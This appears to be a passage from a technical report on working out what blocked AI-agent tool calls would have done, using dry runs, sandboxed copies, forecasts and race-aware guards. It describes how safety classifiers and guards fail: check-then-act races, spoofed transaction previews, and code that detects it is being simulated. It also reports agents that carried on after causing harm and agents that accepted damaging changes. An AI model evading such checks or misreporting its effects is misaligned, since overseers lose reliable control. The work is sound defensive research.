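Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, studied rules that Microsoft's Azure cloud enforces but Terraform doesn't check. For example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region. They derived candidate rules from public projects and tested each one by deploying a configuration that obeyed it and a very similar one that broke it. They kept the rule if only the first deployed successfully.

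The researchers then ran `terraform validate`, which checks a configuration against its formal schema, on about 500 rule-breaking configurations. It flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for unrelated syntax problems, and identified the real fault in about 4%. This is strong evidence that checking a configuration's form misses most faults of this kind. The percentages aren't failure rates for naturally occurring configurations, because the researchers built every case to fail. `validate` is also a weaker check than `plan`.

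When they deployed such configurations, about 75% of the failures appeared when Terraform asked Azure to create the resource. In another 2.43%, the deployment finished without an error but left a different state from the one requested, usually because one resource had overwritten another. An analyst who assumed that a blocked change would either have matched its plan or failed visibly would be wrong in these cases.

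In the same paper, Qiu and colleagues applied their rules to roughly 4,200 public projects that they had already compiled into deployment plans, and found violations in 85 of them, or 2.0%. This is a closer measure of how often a planned change fails, but it is probably too low. The rules cover only 52 types of Azure resource and don't cover an individual account's limits, such as how many machines it may rent. The researchers had also discarded candidate rules that the projects often broke, so the remaining rules could miss a common mistake. However, public projects may be sloppier than the changes a company makes to a live system, which would raise the figure.

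A failed deployment can still change a lot. If two networks have overlapping addresses, Azure will create both and then refuse to connect them. If a call like this is blocked, the outcome it would have had is a half-built system, so it isn't accurate to record that the plan would have been carried out, or enough to record that the call would have failed.

An `apply` that fails partway can also remove resources that were already in use. John (2026), in *The Terraform Plan Validation Gap That Caused a Production Outage*, describes adding permissions to a policy that a company's API gateway relies on. The plan shows an ordinary update, but `apply` deletes the old policy and then fails to create the new one. If an agent's call to make this change had been blocked, a reviewer who judged it by the plan would have called the block a false alarm. The source is one engineer's blog post, so it shows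 that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

Studies of code written by language models report larger numbers, but these are harder to interpret. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) had six models write templates for Amazon's CloudFormation service. Each template went through a format check, a static checker and then a live deployment in an empty account. The most common error, a parameter with no value, made up 14.69% of all errors and appeared only at deployment.

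Terraform catches the equivalent mistake earlier. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), 85.3% of the configurations written by GPT-5.4 passed `validate`, and 73.1% of those then passed `plan`. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 plan failures came from a variable without a value. Engineers often keep such values in a separate file, and some of these plans might have succeeded with that file, so a failed preview doesn't prove that the real call would have failed.

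Even supposedly correct configurations can fail a dry run. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of an existing benchmark's reference answers completed `terraform plan`. The rest failed because of errors in the scripts and missing packages. *TerraProbe* (2026), which evaluates security fixes written by a model, ran its plans with made-up credentials and no contact with the cloud, and 39.6% of 96 fixes passed. This is a sensible way to test code safely, but such a plan can't take account of what is already in a customer's account, so it is little help in working out what a particular blocked call would have changed there.

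None of these studies took a sample of ordinary changes, saved the plan for each, applied it and compared the plan with the result. That comparison would show how often plans match results, which an analyst needs to know, and companies that use Terraform may already have the records to make it.

### Safeguards that look up the state

Some safeguards now look up part of s before they decide. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier receives the repository's current status from git (the standard version-control system for code) before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`. The command's text doesn't show whether there is any such work, but the status lists the files with uncommitted changes. If it lists none, the reset has no uncommitted work to destroy. Otherwise, the list shows which files are at risk.

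The classifier also checks whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted, because code that is routinely pushed to the team's own private repository could leak if it were pushed to a public one.

A two-week pilot provides some evidence that this kind of information helps. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including the git state, the repository's visibility and rules for handling data. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the state checks. The attacks were also deliberately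 more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes.

These lookups could also help recover the missing outcome. If an operator stored the git status with each blocked reset, an analyst could later list the files that would have lost changes, although the status wouldn't show whether those changes were worth keeping. Anthropic describes the lookup as an input to the classifier's decision and doesn't mention using it this way.

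Research systems look up more information. The safeguard built by Sankar and colleagues takes a snapshot of the relevant records before it evaluates a call, so it can detect that a flight has already departed or that an order belongs to another customer. In simulated customer service tests, 268 of the 1,702 calls it stopped involved something the customer didn't own, which can't be determined from the call alone.

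*StateMirror* (2026) describes a system that checks a coding agent's assumptions against the file system and the tools' own definitions before a call runs. In one example, an agent tries to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the tool would treat "100" as the name of a file. The system finds the mistake by checking whether a file with that name exists. It is meant to prevent wasted steps, but the same check would identify blocked calls that could never have worked.

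### Hints about what a tool does

The Model Context Protocol's read-only and destructive hints are a poor substitute for computing what a blocked call would have done, because publishers write them before any call exists and each hint applies to every call the tool receives. A tool that drops database tables has the same hint whether the agent names an empty test table or the customer records. The hint is the publisher's declaration about f, made without knowing s or a.

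The declaration may also be false. Under the protocol's specification, client software must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Yao and colleagues had language models read the source code of a sample of tools from the protocol's official registry and judge which were destructive. Their figures imply that about 5.4% of the destructive tools they had flagged were declared read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. The share rises to at least 10.6% when the tools that their rule-based program missed are included. Human reviewers were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and they agreed with the models on 51. In the other five cases, the models had classified something as destructive that the reviewers considered reversible or harmless, so the true share may be a little lower.

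Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect models to tools. In 39 of them, the destructive hint had no effect on whether someone had to approve a call.

Missing hints are a bigger problem than false ones. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, 65.8% of tools had a value for the destructive hint, but the hint applies only to tools that aren't marked read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had an applicable value, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. The specification treats a tool with no hints as destructive, which is a cautious default for deciding when to ask a user. An analyst using this default to label blocked calls would count a weather lookup as destructive if its publisher had left the hints blank.

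## What does running the call on a copy add, and can a forecast replace it?

The most reliable way to learn what `python cleanup.py` would have done is to run it on a copy of the environment state. The difficulty is keeping the run from changing anything outside the copy. Databases, file systems and operating systems each have their own way to prevent such changes.

### Rolling back a database transaction

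A transaction is a group of database statements that take effect together or not at all. After running the statements, the user either commits, which makes the changes permanent, or rolls back, which discards them. An analyst can find out what the coupon deletion would have done by opening a transaction, running the `DELETE`, looking at the tables and rolling back.

Inside the transaction, the database does nearly everything it would do in a real deletion. It follows the links to other tables and fires any triggers, so the analyst only has to compare the tables before and after.

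Some effects survive a rollback. Databases often number new rows from a counter called a sequence, and PostgreSQL doesn't reset the counter after a rollback, because another user may already have taken the next number. If a trigger adds a row to an audit table for each of 300 deleted coupons, and the deletion is rolled back, the audit table's numbering will skip 300 numbers. The gap is usually harmless. It's worse if the trigger calls a program outside the database, such as one that emails the customers whose coupons were deleted, because a rollback can't unsend the emails.

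The rollback can also fail to undo anything. MySQL commits automatically when it runs a statement that drops a table, so an analyst who tries to preview the loss of a table this way really loses it. The agent's own text may also contain a `COMMIT`, which would end the transaction and save the changes. And a database can postpone some checks until the moment of commit, in which case a rolled-back run may succeed where the real one would have failed. (PostgreSQL has a command that makes it do these checks early.)

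It's therefore safer to run the transaction on a restored backup than on the live database, where anyone else trying to change those coupons would also have to wait until it ended. But the live database's rows are current, and nobody has to copy them.

### Holding file changes for review

Ordinary file systems don't offer a rollback like this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) present YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They first collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell treats "~" as shorthand for that directory.

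In 68% of the reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack and recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People choose which failures to report, so this isn't the rate for all mistakes, but it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what a command did.

YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk. It keeps new and edited file contents in a separate store, and its "override tree" lists every path where the agent's view differs from the disk. A journal records each change in order.

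Suppose a folder called `reports` contains `draft.txt` and `final.txt`. The agent deletes the draft and then renames the folder `archive`. (This is a simpler version of an example in the paper.)

1. For the deletion, YoloFS marks `reports/draft.txt` as absent in the override tree. It adds the deletion to the journal, with a note of where the contents were. The file stays on the disk, but if the agent lists the folder it sees only `final.txt`.
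2. For the rename, YoloFS makes `archive` point to the folder that the disk still calls `reports`. It moves the mark for the missing draft to `archive/draft.txt` and marks `reports` as absent. It copies no contents, so renaming a folder of large videos takes no longer than renaming an empty one.
3. When the agent has finished, a separate program replays the journal, compares the result with the disk, and shows the user that `reports` has become `archive` and the draft is gone.
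4. If the user commits, the program makes both changes on the disk. If the user aborts, YoloFS clears the tree, the store and the journal, and the disk is as it was. The agent can do neither.

YoloFS also puts a marker in the journal after each command, so it can list each command's changes separately. That list is very close to the diff an analyst wants for a blocked call. An operator could run each blocked command in YoloFS, save the list of changes and abort, although Zhong and colleagues didn't use it this way.

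The YoloFS tests used 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The damage came from a readable script in some tasks and a compiled program in others. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. In the other, it took the compiled program apart and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, which showed it the changed files after each command, Claude Code undid the damage in eight tasks.

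In the remaining three, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude treated as a normal part of deployment. The diff contained the damage in all 11 tasks, so the file system recovered the effect every time, and the failures were in the agent's judgment. YoloFS was still holding the changes, so a user could have rejected them. But a program stood in for the user in these tests, so we don't know whether a person would have noticed the damage.

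The researchers designed the 11 tasks themselves, and no project had more than 41 lines of code, so 8 out of 11 is better treated as an illustration than as an estimate of the general success rate. YoloFS didn't hinder routine work. On 112 file tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced interruptions to the user from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4.

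A file system can undo a deletion, but it can't take back data that a program has already read. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, a routine command for compiling a program. A malicious component of the program reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other machines. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command opens such a file.

An analyst faces the same danger when testing a blocked command. If the copy contains the real key and has a working network connection, the test can leak the key just as the real command would have. The copy should have a dummy key, no network, or both.

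### Containing the processes as well

A command can also start other programs that keep running after it finishes. If a blocked command would have started a job that deletes old files every hour, discarding the file changes after a test won't stop that job.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a "branch context", which gives a group of processes its own view of the files. The view is copy-on-write, so the branch shares each original file until one of its processes changes it, when the system makes a private copy. The branch ends by either committing its changes to the original or aborting, which discards the changes and stops the processes.

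Wang and Zheng designed this branching for agents that try several solutions at once and keep the first that works. With only one branch, an agent can try something and undo it. To study a blocked call, an analyst would run it in a branch, record the changes, and always abort the branch.

Only the file part, BranchFS, has been built so far. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and discarding a megabyte of changes took under a millisecond. On a single machine, then, copying seems fast enough to use for every blocked file command.

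Stopping the processes is harder, because a program can leave its process group and survive when the group is shut down. More reliable methods generally need administrator rights or advance setup. Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux system call to solve this, but it is still a design.

BranchFS also follows links to absolute locations outside the branch. If `build` is a link to a shared drive, for example, a test run of `rm -rf $BUILD/*`, the deletion of old build files discussed earlier, could delete the real files on that drive. YoloFS is meant to avoid this by covering the whole file system rather than one folder. When Zhong and colleagues compared the two on a realistic programming job, a bug stopped BranchFS after the first step, though they were testing a competitor to their own system. Both systems are research prototypes, so an operator should check that a copy really confines a command's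 effects before running anything dangerous in it.

### Undoing changes and holding messages

Cordon, a system from Chen and colleagues, applies file changes to a private version of the workspace, called shadow state. It holds outgoing actions, such as a chat message or a request to another company's service, in an outbox. Before anything becomes permanent, Cordon checks the whole task together, taking account of intent, authority and policy. It then either makes the file changes real and sends what is in the outbox, or discards both.

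Shadow state provides much more information than the outbox. If the agent deletes a file in shadow state, an analyst can see what later commands do without it. A message in the outbox hasn't reached anyone, so the analyst has its text and address but no reply, and can't see how the agent would have used one. In the earlier notation, shadow state provides the local part of f(s, a, u), while for an outside action the outbox provides only a.

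Cordon also runs the local part of a call before deciding whether to allow it, whereas an ordinary safeguard decides from the request and leaves somebody to reconstruct the effect later. In one test, an agent investigating a fault in an online checkout ran a routine-looking helper command that added data to an SSH configuration file. This wasn't evident from the request, but the change appeared in shadow state and Cordon blocked it. In another test, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

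In both cases the local effect was available at the moment of the block. If an operator saved it, the log would contain the part of Y(1) that is hardest to reconstruct later, once the files have changed. This seems like a big advantage of running the call on a copy before deciding whether to block it, whether or not the decisions are better.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a risky action that an unprotected agent completed. Cordon stopped the action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences, with one type tested on each workflow, stopped it in time in 14. The researchers built the workflows around risks that become apparent only when several steps are connected, which is what Cordon does. The perfect score therefore shows that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often it would catch mistakes that nobody had planned.

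Their rollback test is more useful for judging how complete a copy is. In 15 trials, they let an agent's bad step run, undid it and checked whether work could continue. Cordon left no differences in the files, and work could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, mainly because git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. A more thorough git cleanup usually removed those too, but work still could not continue in 3 trials because git did not restore the files' permissions. An analyst who uses a git checkout as the copy of s could get a wrong diff for the same reasons.

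To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out several folders that change often, including `.git`, where git stores a project's history and local branches. A command that deleted local branches might therefore appear to have changed nothing.

### What a copy leaves out

Running a call on a copy shows many of the effects that a dry run misses. In the Ansible example, the first task really installs the web server, so the configuration file exists when the second task begins. Scripts run, triggers fire, and if the third command in a chain fails, the analyst can see what the first two changed.

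But the copy doesn't include other companies' services. Suppose a blocked script would have downloaded a supplier's price list and updated an online shop. With the network switched off, the download fails, and the script might stop, keep the old prices or blank them all. None of these results shows what the script would have done with the real price list. With the network on, the test might place a real order. A common compromise is to use a fake service that returns a plausible reply, but then the result depends on which reply somebody chose.

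Restrictions on the copy can also cause false failures. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) that prevented ordinary builds and tests from working. A command that fails in a sandbox might have succeeded on the real machine.

Sometimes the operator can't copy the data because privacy rules or a contract limit which people and systems can handle customer records. The operator can then replace the names and addresses with invented ones and keep the rest. This would work well for the shop that nearly deleted 1,204 inactive customers, because the command selected customers by login date. It would fail for a command that merged customers with similar names, since the invented names would match differently from the real ones.

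The copy also has no other users. On the real system, the blocked call might have overwritten an edit a colleague was making to one of the same files, or waited for a customer to finish an order that used one of the coupons. An analyst can reproduce these interactions only if someone recorded what the other users were doing and when.

### Asking a language model instead

When nobody can run the call, a language model can still predict the result from the proposed call and the available context. In 2023, the ToolEmu system already used a language model to write tools' replies so that researchers could test agents without building the tools.

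Several recent safeguards use forecasts to decide whether a call may run, and an analyst could also use forecasts to label calls that a safeguard has already blocked. This would be convenient because a forecast needs no copy of the data, can cover a bank transfer as easily as a file deletion, and a model can nearly always produce one. The usefulness of the labels would depend on how often the forecasts are right.

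The most relevant evidence comes from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs from two benchmarks. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with rules about who may use or share what, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. At each step, a model received the history so far and the agent's proposed action, and predicted whether that action or a later one in the run would break a safety rule. The forecasts reached up to five actions ahead on HarnessAudit and two on IS-Bench.

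Because most actions are harmless, the models could be fairly accurate overall while missing many of the violations. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 actions break a rule, and a model catches 10 of them with no false alarms. It is right about 960 actions, so its accuracy is 96%, but its recall, the share of violations it caught, is only 20%. Anyone who used this model to label blocked calls would record most of the violations as harmless.

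For several models, recall dropped sharply when the forecast went beyond the current action. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, lost relatively little recall on HarnessAudit, and some household results improved again at later steps.

The drop could occur even if the models understood the tools. To predict whether the agent will break a rule four actions later, a forecaster also has to guess what the agent will do in between. Zhao and colleagues scored these predictions against a single recorded run, but Canale and Soulis found that the same agent, restarted from the same point, sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A forecaster that understood every tool perfectly would therefore still get some of these questions wrong.

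The forecasts most relevant to a blocked call's immediate effect are those about the current action, which were generally better than the others. But they only answer a yes-or-no question about rules. A model could correctly predict that a deletion will break a rule without knowing which files it would delete. The study didn't test whether models can predict the diff a call would produce, so it provides no direct evidence that a forecast can replace a run on a copy.

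### Safer behaviour is not the same as accurate labels

Zhao and colleagues also used forecasts to guard working agents. In the "enforced" version, a guard obtained a forecast for each action it was set to check and blocked the action if the predicted risk was too high. After a block, the agent read the feedback and proposed a different action. The researchers measured "safety adherence", a score out of 100 that falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, data or the flow of information.

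With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent on HarnessAudit, adherence was 76.8 without forecasts, 85.1 with enforced forecasts, and 84.7 when evidence from running each proposed action in a separate sandbox replaced the forecasts. In this test, forecasts improved adherence about as much as running the call did.

This doesn't follow, because adherence measures how the guarded agent behaved over the whole task, not whether the guard was right about the calls it blocked. When the researchers reversed the forecasts, adherence rose to 90.1, even though the guard was now blocking actions the model had predicted were safe and allowing those it had predicted were risky.

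The table shows adherence on HarnessAudit for the three agents that had all four conditions, with the task completion score in brackets.

| Agent | No forecast | Enforced forecast | Sandbox evidence | Reversed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 (83.6) | 85.1 (82.4) | 84.7 (78.3) | 90.1 (13.7) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 (85.7) | 74.5 (77.3) | 73.8 (78.6) | 87.4 (19.8) |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 (88.1) | 72.2 (88.2) | 82.4 (89.7) | 100.0 (4.7) |

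Adherence was probably highest with reversed forecasts because the agents got very little done, which gave them few chances to break a rule. Gemini, for example, adhered perfectly but completed almost nothing. High adherence therefore doesn't show that the labels were accurate.

A milder change supports the same conclusion. Replacing the guard's explanations with irrelevant text, while keeping its risk judgments, raised Qwen's adherence from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. So at least for Qwen, the safety gain didn't depend on a correct explanation of what the action would do. Gemini's adherence, however, fell without the explanations.

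Good predictions can also fail to improve behaviour. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact clone of their environment before acting. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most of the models did worse on average with the clone than without it. Because the clone was exact, its predictions were correct, but anyone judging them by the agents' success would have concluded that they were poor. The study used visual games and robot tasks, so the result may not carry over to tool calls.

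The sandbox column therefore can't show how copies compare with forecasts as a source of labels. Its results on behaviour are also mixed, with the sandbox and the forecast nearly level for Qwen and GLM but the sandbox ten points ahead for Gemini. The sandbox runs also tested one action at a time, and the agents went on to break rules in later steps.

A forecast can change even when the danger hasn't, as happened in one of the household runs. An agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked it, and the forecaster recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't support switching it off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the strip was still live, but the forecaster now put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The guard allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. Labels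 this inconsistent are hard to use in a count of prevented harm. Rerunning a deterministic call from the same saved state would give the same effect each time.

Forecasting can also take a lot of compute. On HarnessAudit, the enforced version used about 850,000 tokens per task on average, 6.3 times as many as with no forecasts. On the household tasks, it used about 3.2 times as many. These figures include the agent's revised attempts, so labelling one blocked call afterwards would take far fewer tokens. But where a copy is available, saving compute is not a strong reason to use a forecast instead.

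Forecasts are more promising for the parts of the outcome that a copy can't supply. Suppose a safeguard stops an AI agent from paying a shop's supplier. An analyst can run the shop's software on a copy twice, with a fake bank that accepts the payment in one run and refuses it in the other. The software computes the shop's records in both cases, so the forecast only has to estimate how likely the real bank was to accept. If neither result would have harmed the shop, the analyst doesn't need the forecast.

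The analyst should test the forecaster on calls with known results before relying on such estimates. For calls that touch only the operator's own systems, runs on a copy can provide those results, even if a safeguard blocked the calls. The bank's decisions are harder to check because the only ones on record are for payments that were let through.

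## What if the environment was not as the preview assumed?

A dry run or a test on a copy shows what a blocked call would have done to the state the analyst used. The real state might have been different, because the analyst may not have captured all of the environment, or the environment may have changed between the preview and the moment the call would have taken effect.

The shop whose agent proposed deleting 1,204 inactive customers might keep loyalty points in a separate system that nobody copied. The preview then couldn't show what the deletion would have done to the points, but a copy that included them could fix this. Even if the copy was complete, one of those customers might have logged in ten minutes after it was made, for the first time in years. A deletion after that login would have removed only 1,203 customers. To account for the login, the analyst needs a record of later changes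 and an estimate of when the call would have run.

That estimate can be difficult because a blocked call never ran, so it has no execution time. It would probably have run within seconds if a classifier had approved it, but a call that needed a person's approval would have waited until that person responded. The analyst can sometimes avoid choosing a time by computing the effect at several plausible times, since the results will be the same if nothing relevant changed between them.

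### The gap between the check and the action

Programmers call this problem a "time-of-check to time-of-use" race. A program checks a condition, and the condition changes before the program acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied such races in agents built on language models.

The earlier example of promoting a saved dataset shows how a race can happen. The times below are invented. The version number goes up whenever somebody changes the dataset's record.

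| Time | Event | Version | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the dataset's record | 17 | Passed |
| 10:00:20 | The agent proposes promoting the dataset for wider use | 17 | Passed |
| 10:00:21 | A preflight check rereads the record and finds no problem | 17 | Passed |
| 10:00:22 | Another program records a failed validation | 18 | Failed |
| 10:00:23 | The promotion takes effect | 18 | Failed |

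The preflight check was correct but didn't help, because the check and the promotion are separate steps. An analyst who previewed the call at 10:00:21 would have the same problem.

The gap can be even shorter in a web browser. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies cases where an agent picks a target on a page and the page changes before the click, so the same click does something else. To work out what a blocked click would have done, an analyst needs the page as it would have been at the click, which may differ from the screenshot the agent used.

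There is little evidence on how often these races matter in ordinary use. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, *Mind the Gap* used 66 test tasks and reduced the rate of such flaws in agents' runs from 12% to 8%. A flaw here is a sequence of calls that leaves a gap between the check and the action, and perhaps nothing relevant happens in most of these gaps. One of the countermeasures in *Mind the Gap* merges the checking tool and the acting tool into a single call.

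### Which changes matter to a pending call?

Zheng and colleagues tested how well different checks handle changes that occur during the gap. They defined sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role, and declared the conditions under which each is safe. For example, a dataset is safe to promote if it has passed validation, its data is intact, policy allows the promotion and nobody has already promoted it.

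They then compared several guards, which are checks built into the write itself, so that the database tests the condition and makes the change in one step. A *global-change guard* blocks the write if anything in the environment has changed since the agent's read. A *version guard* blocks it if the record the agent read has a new version. A *condition guard* blocks it only if one of the declared safety conditions no longer holds. For the dataset, they work like this:

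| Change before the promotion | Global-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit field changes, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Another program writes a monitoring note, version stays 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

The researchers collected 3,456 proposed calls from three language models, froze them, and replayed each one under every guard in a simulator, so any difference in the results came from the guards and not from variation in the models' output. They also built the sixteen operations on a real PostgreSQL database and ran the frozen calls again there, along with a set of scripted calls.

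The researchers tested each policy on 3,520 scripted calls. In 1,600 of them, somebody else's write broke a safety condition. Another 1,600 had a harmless change, and the remaining 320 had no change. If a policy left a gap between its check and its write, the researchers made the change during that gap.

| Policy | Unsafe writes (of 3,520 calls) | Harmless changes blocked (of 1,600) |
|---|---|---|
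| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate preflight check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Global-change guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard, using the version the software recorded | 0% | 80% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

The preflight check let through all 1,600 calls that had become unsafe, the same as having no check. The version guard blocked 1,280 of the 1,600 calls (80%) made after a harmless change, because those changes had altered the record that the agent had read.

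These figures largely follow from the mix of cases the researchers chose, so they aren't estimates of how often races cause damage in practice. The researchers also ran a test in which other programs wrote at random times. In one busy setting, writing with no check was unsafe in 66% of attempts. With the preflight check, at most 0.2% of attempts led to unsafe writes in any setting. The simulated agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds before acting, and the preflight check reread the record after the pause, so other programs had very little time to write between the check and the agent's own write.

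A preview taken just before the call would have run is unlikely to be out of date, unless someone is deliberately trying to change the environment between the two. It is much less reliable if a twenty-minute wait for approval comes after it.

The three main models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion, gave similar results, which is unsurprising because the researchers scripted the races.

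The models' proposals did reveal a fault that the scripted calls had missed. Each model had to state which version of the record it had read, and some often got this wrong. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals. A version guard that relied on the models' numbers allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions across the three models, because a wrong number sometimes matched the record's new version. When the software kept track of the version number itself, the guard allowed no unsafe writes.

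### Conditions that nobody declared

The condition guard did so well because the researchers had declared the right conditions. They also tested five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover:

- A new program starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants the role it was for.
- Someone promotes a newer version of the dataset first.
- Someone else is already replacing the password or key that the agent is about to replace.
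- The pool of machines runs out of spare capacity before the agent expands a job.

All five changes got past the condition guard in every trial. The version guard stopped three, because they altered the record it checked. It missed the new use of the file and the exhausted capacity, which the database stored in other tables. An analyst who finds an unexplained version change should therefore investigate it, even if every condition on the list still holds.

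Adding the missing condition to the list may not be enough. The researchers added a check for programs using the file, and it worked if the other program had finished registering its use. If that program was still registering, the check read the database as it was before the registration finished, and all 100 test deletions went ahead. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to lock the same record before continuing.

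A saved copy can have a similar fault. If a backup captures the list of files at noon and the list of programs using them a minute later, the copy may show a combination that never existed. A preview run on that copy could be wrong even if each list was accurate when the backup captured it.

### When does a change make a label wrong?

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a version conflict, where something the agent read has a new version, from a decision conflict, where the change removes the justification for the pending action. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The version changes if the customer's display name changes, the limit falls to £90, the limit falls to £50, or another worker has already issued the refund, but only the last two remove the justification for the refund.

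In their tests, replanning after every version change threw out all 84,000 proposals that were still justified. Their system, which rechecks only the conditions a change could affect, made no mistakes. But the researchers took the correct answers from the same rules that the system checks, and the 84,000 proposals are repetitions of six basic cases. The results show that the software applies its rules correctly, but they don't show whether developers would think of the right rules.

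Likewise, a changed version makes a blocked call's computed label wrong only if it changes a fact the label depends on. The effect and harm labels can depend on different facts. If the refund limit falls to £50 but the payment service doesn't enforce it, the blocked call would still have paid out £80. The computed effect is still correct, but the judgment of harm may change because the agent no longer had the authority to pay that much. In the inactive-customer example, one late login changes the diff by one customer and their orders, but probably doesn't change anyone's view of whether the deletion would have been a mistake.

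An analyst can log what the call reads while it runs on the copy, then check whether any of it changed before the call would have taken effect. If nothing changed, the computed effect still holds. Otherwise the analyst reruns the call on the later state, and may well get the same result.

The log has to cover searches as well as the records they return. The result of a command that deletes expired coupons could change if a coupon it didn't match expires a minute later, or if somebody adds a new coupon with an expiry date in the past.

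### Previewing a blockchain transaction

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, is a useful comparison because the effects of its operations are unusually well defined. Every computer on the network that runs the same transactions in the same order from the same state gets the same result. Some wallets, which are programs for signing transactions, therefore simulate a transaction and show the user the result before they sign.

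The preview can still be wrong, because the network fixes the starting state only when it places the transaction in a block, an ordered batch of transactions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) reported in *Forerunner* that a computer on the network typically ran a transaction several seconds to several minutes after first receiving it. Other transactions can change the state in the meantime.

Thieves have exploited this delay. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes the theft of 143.45 ETH, Ethereum's currency, worth about $460,895. A fraudulent website offered the victim a payout, and the wallet's simulation showed them receiving a tiny sum. The thieves then changed the contract's stored data. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet. The preview showed what the transaction would have done in the earlier state. A new simulation just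 before signing could have revealed the change.

ScamSniffer offers a product against such scams, and SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* repeats its account without independent confirmation. But *WalletProbe* (2025) provides separate evidence of the underlying weakness. It tested 39 popular browser extensions, most of them wallets, and found that all ten with a simulator could be misled in a similar way. The simulators run one transaction alone, so they can't account for another that the network places ahead of it in the same block. The paper calls this an inherent limitation of simulators.

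*WalletProbe* also found that two of the wallets used defaults, such as a transaction fee rate of zero, for values that aren't available during a simulation. A malicious contract can check for such a default and behave harmlessly only when it finds one. The researchers found 26 contracts whose behaviour depended on values of this kind, and both wallets stopped showing previews for these transactions after the researchers reported the problem. A malicious script could use the same trick in an analyst's copy of the environment, for example by checking for a network connection.

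Even an honest contract can be hard to preview if its result depends on chance. In *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly*, a talk based on two years of simulating users' transactions, Persson (2024) lists randomness among the reasons that outcomes differ from the simulation.

Forerunner, a system for running Ethereum transactions faster, allows for changes in state between the preview and the real run. While a transaction waits, the system runs it against several possible future states and records the conditions under which it would take the same path through the code. When the real state is known, Forerunner checks those conditions. If they hold, it runs a much shorter program on the real values, which gives the same result as the full transaction. Otherwise, it runs the transaction in full. In a test on 13 million live transactions, this made execution about six times as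 fast overall.

Analysts could save the label for a blocked call along with the conditions it depends on. "The call would have deleted the report if nobody had moved or locked it first" is more useful than "the call would have deleted the report", because somebody can check the condition later without running the call.

### What to save at the moment of a block

A basic log of blocked calls doesn't contain enough information for these checks. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, requires a denied call to leave a record of the decision and a final status of "cancelled". Those two entries are enough to count the blocks but not to compute what the calls would have done. An operator who wants to compute effects later should also save the following, besides the call itself:

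| What to save | What it is for | In the dataset example |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | Finding the right copy on which to run the call | The database backup closest to the block |
| Versions read | Checking which facts changed afterwards | Version 17 of the dataset's record |
| Permissions and approvals | Working out whether the call could have run, and whether anyone had authorised it | The agent's right to promote datasets, and the policy in force |
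| Time | Settling anything that depends on dates, and placing the call among other changes | 10:00:21 |
| Remote replies | Reusing answers that a service might not give again | An outside validator's reply of "passed" |

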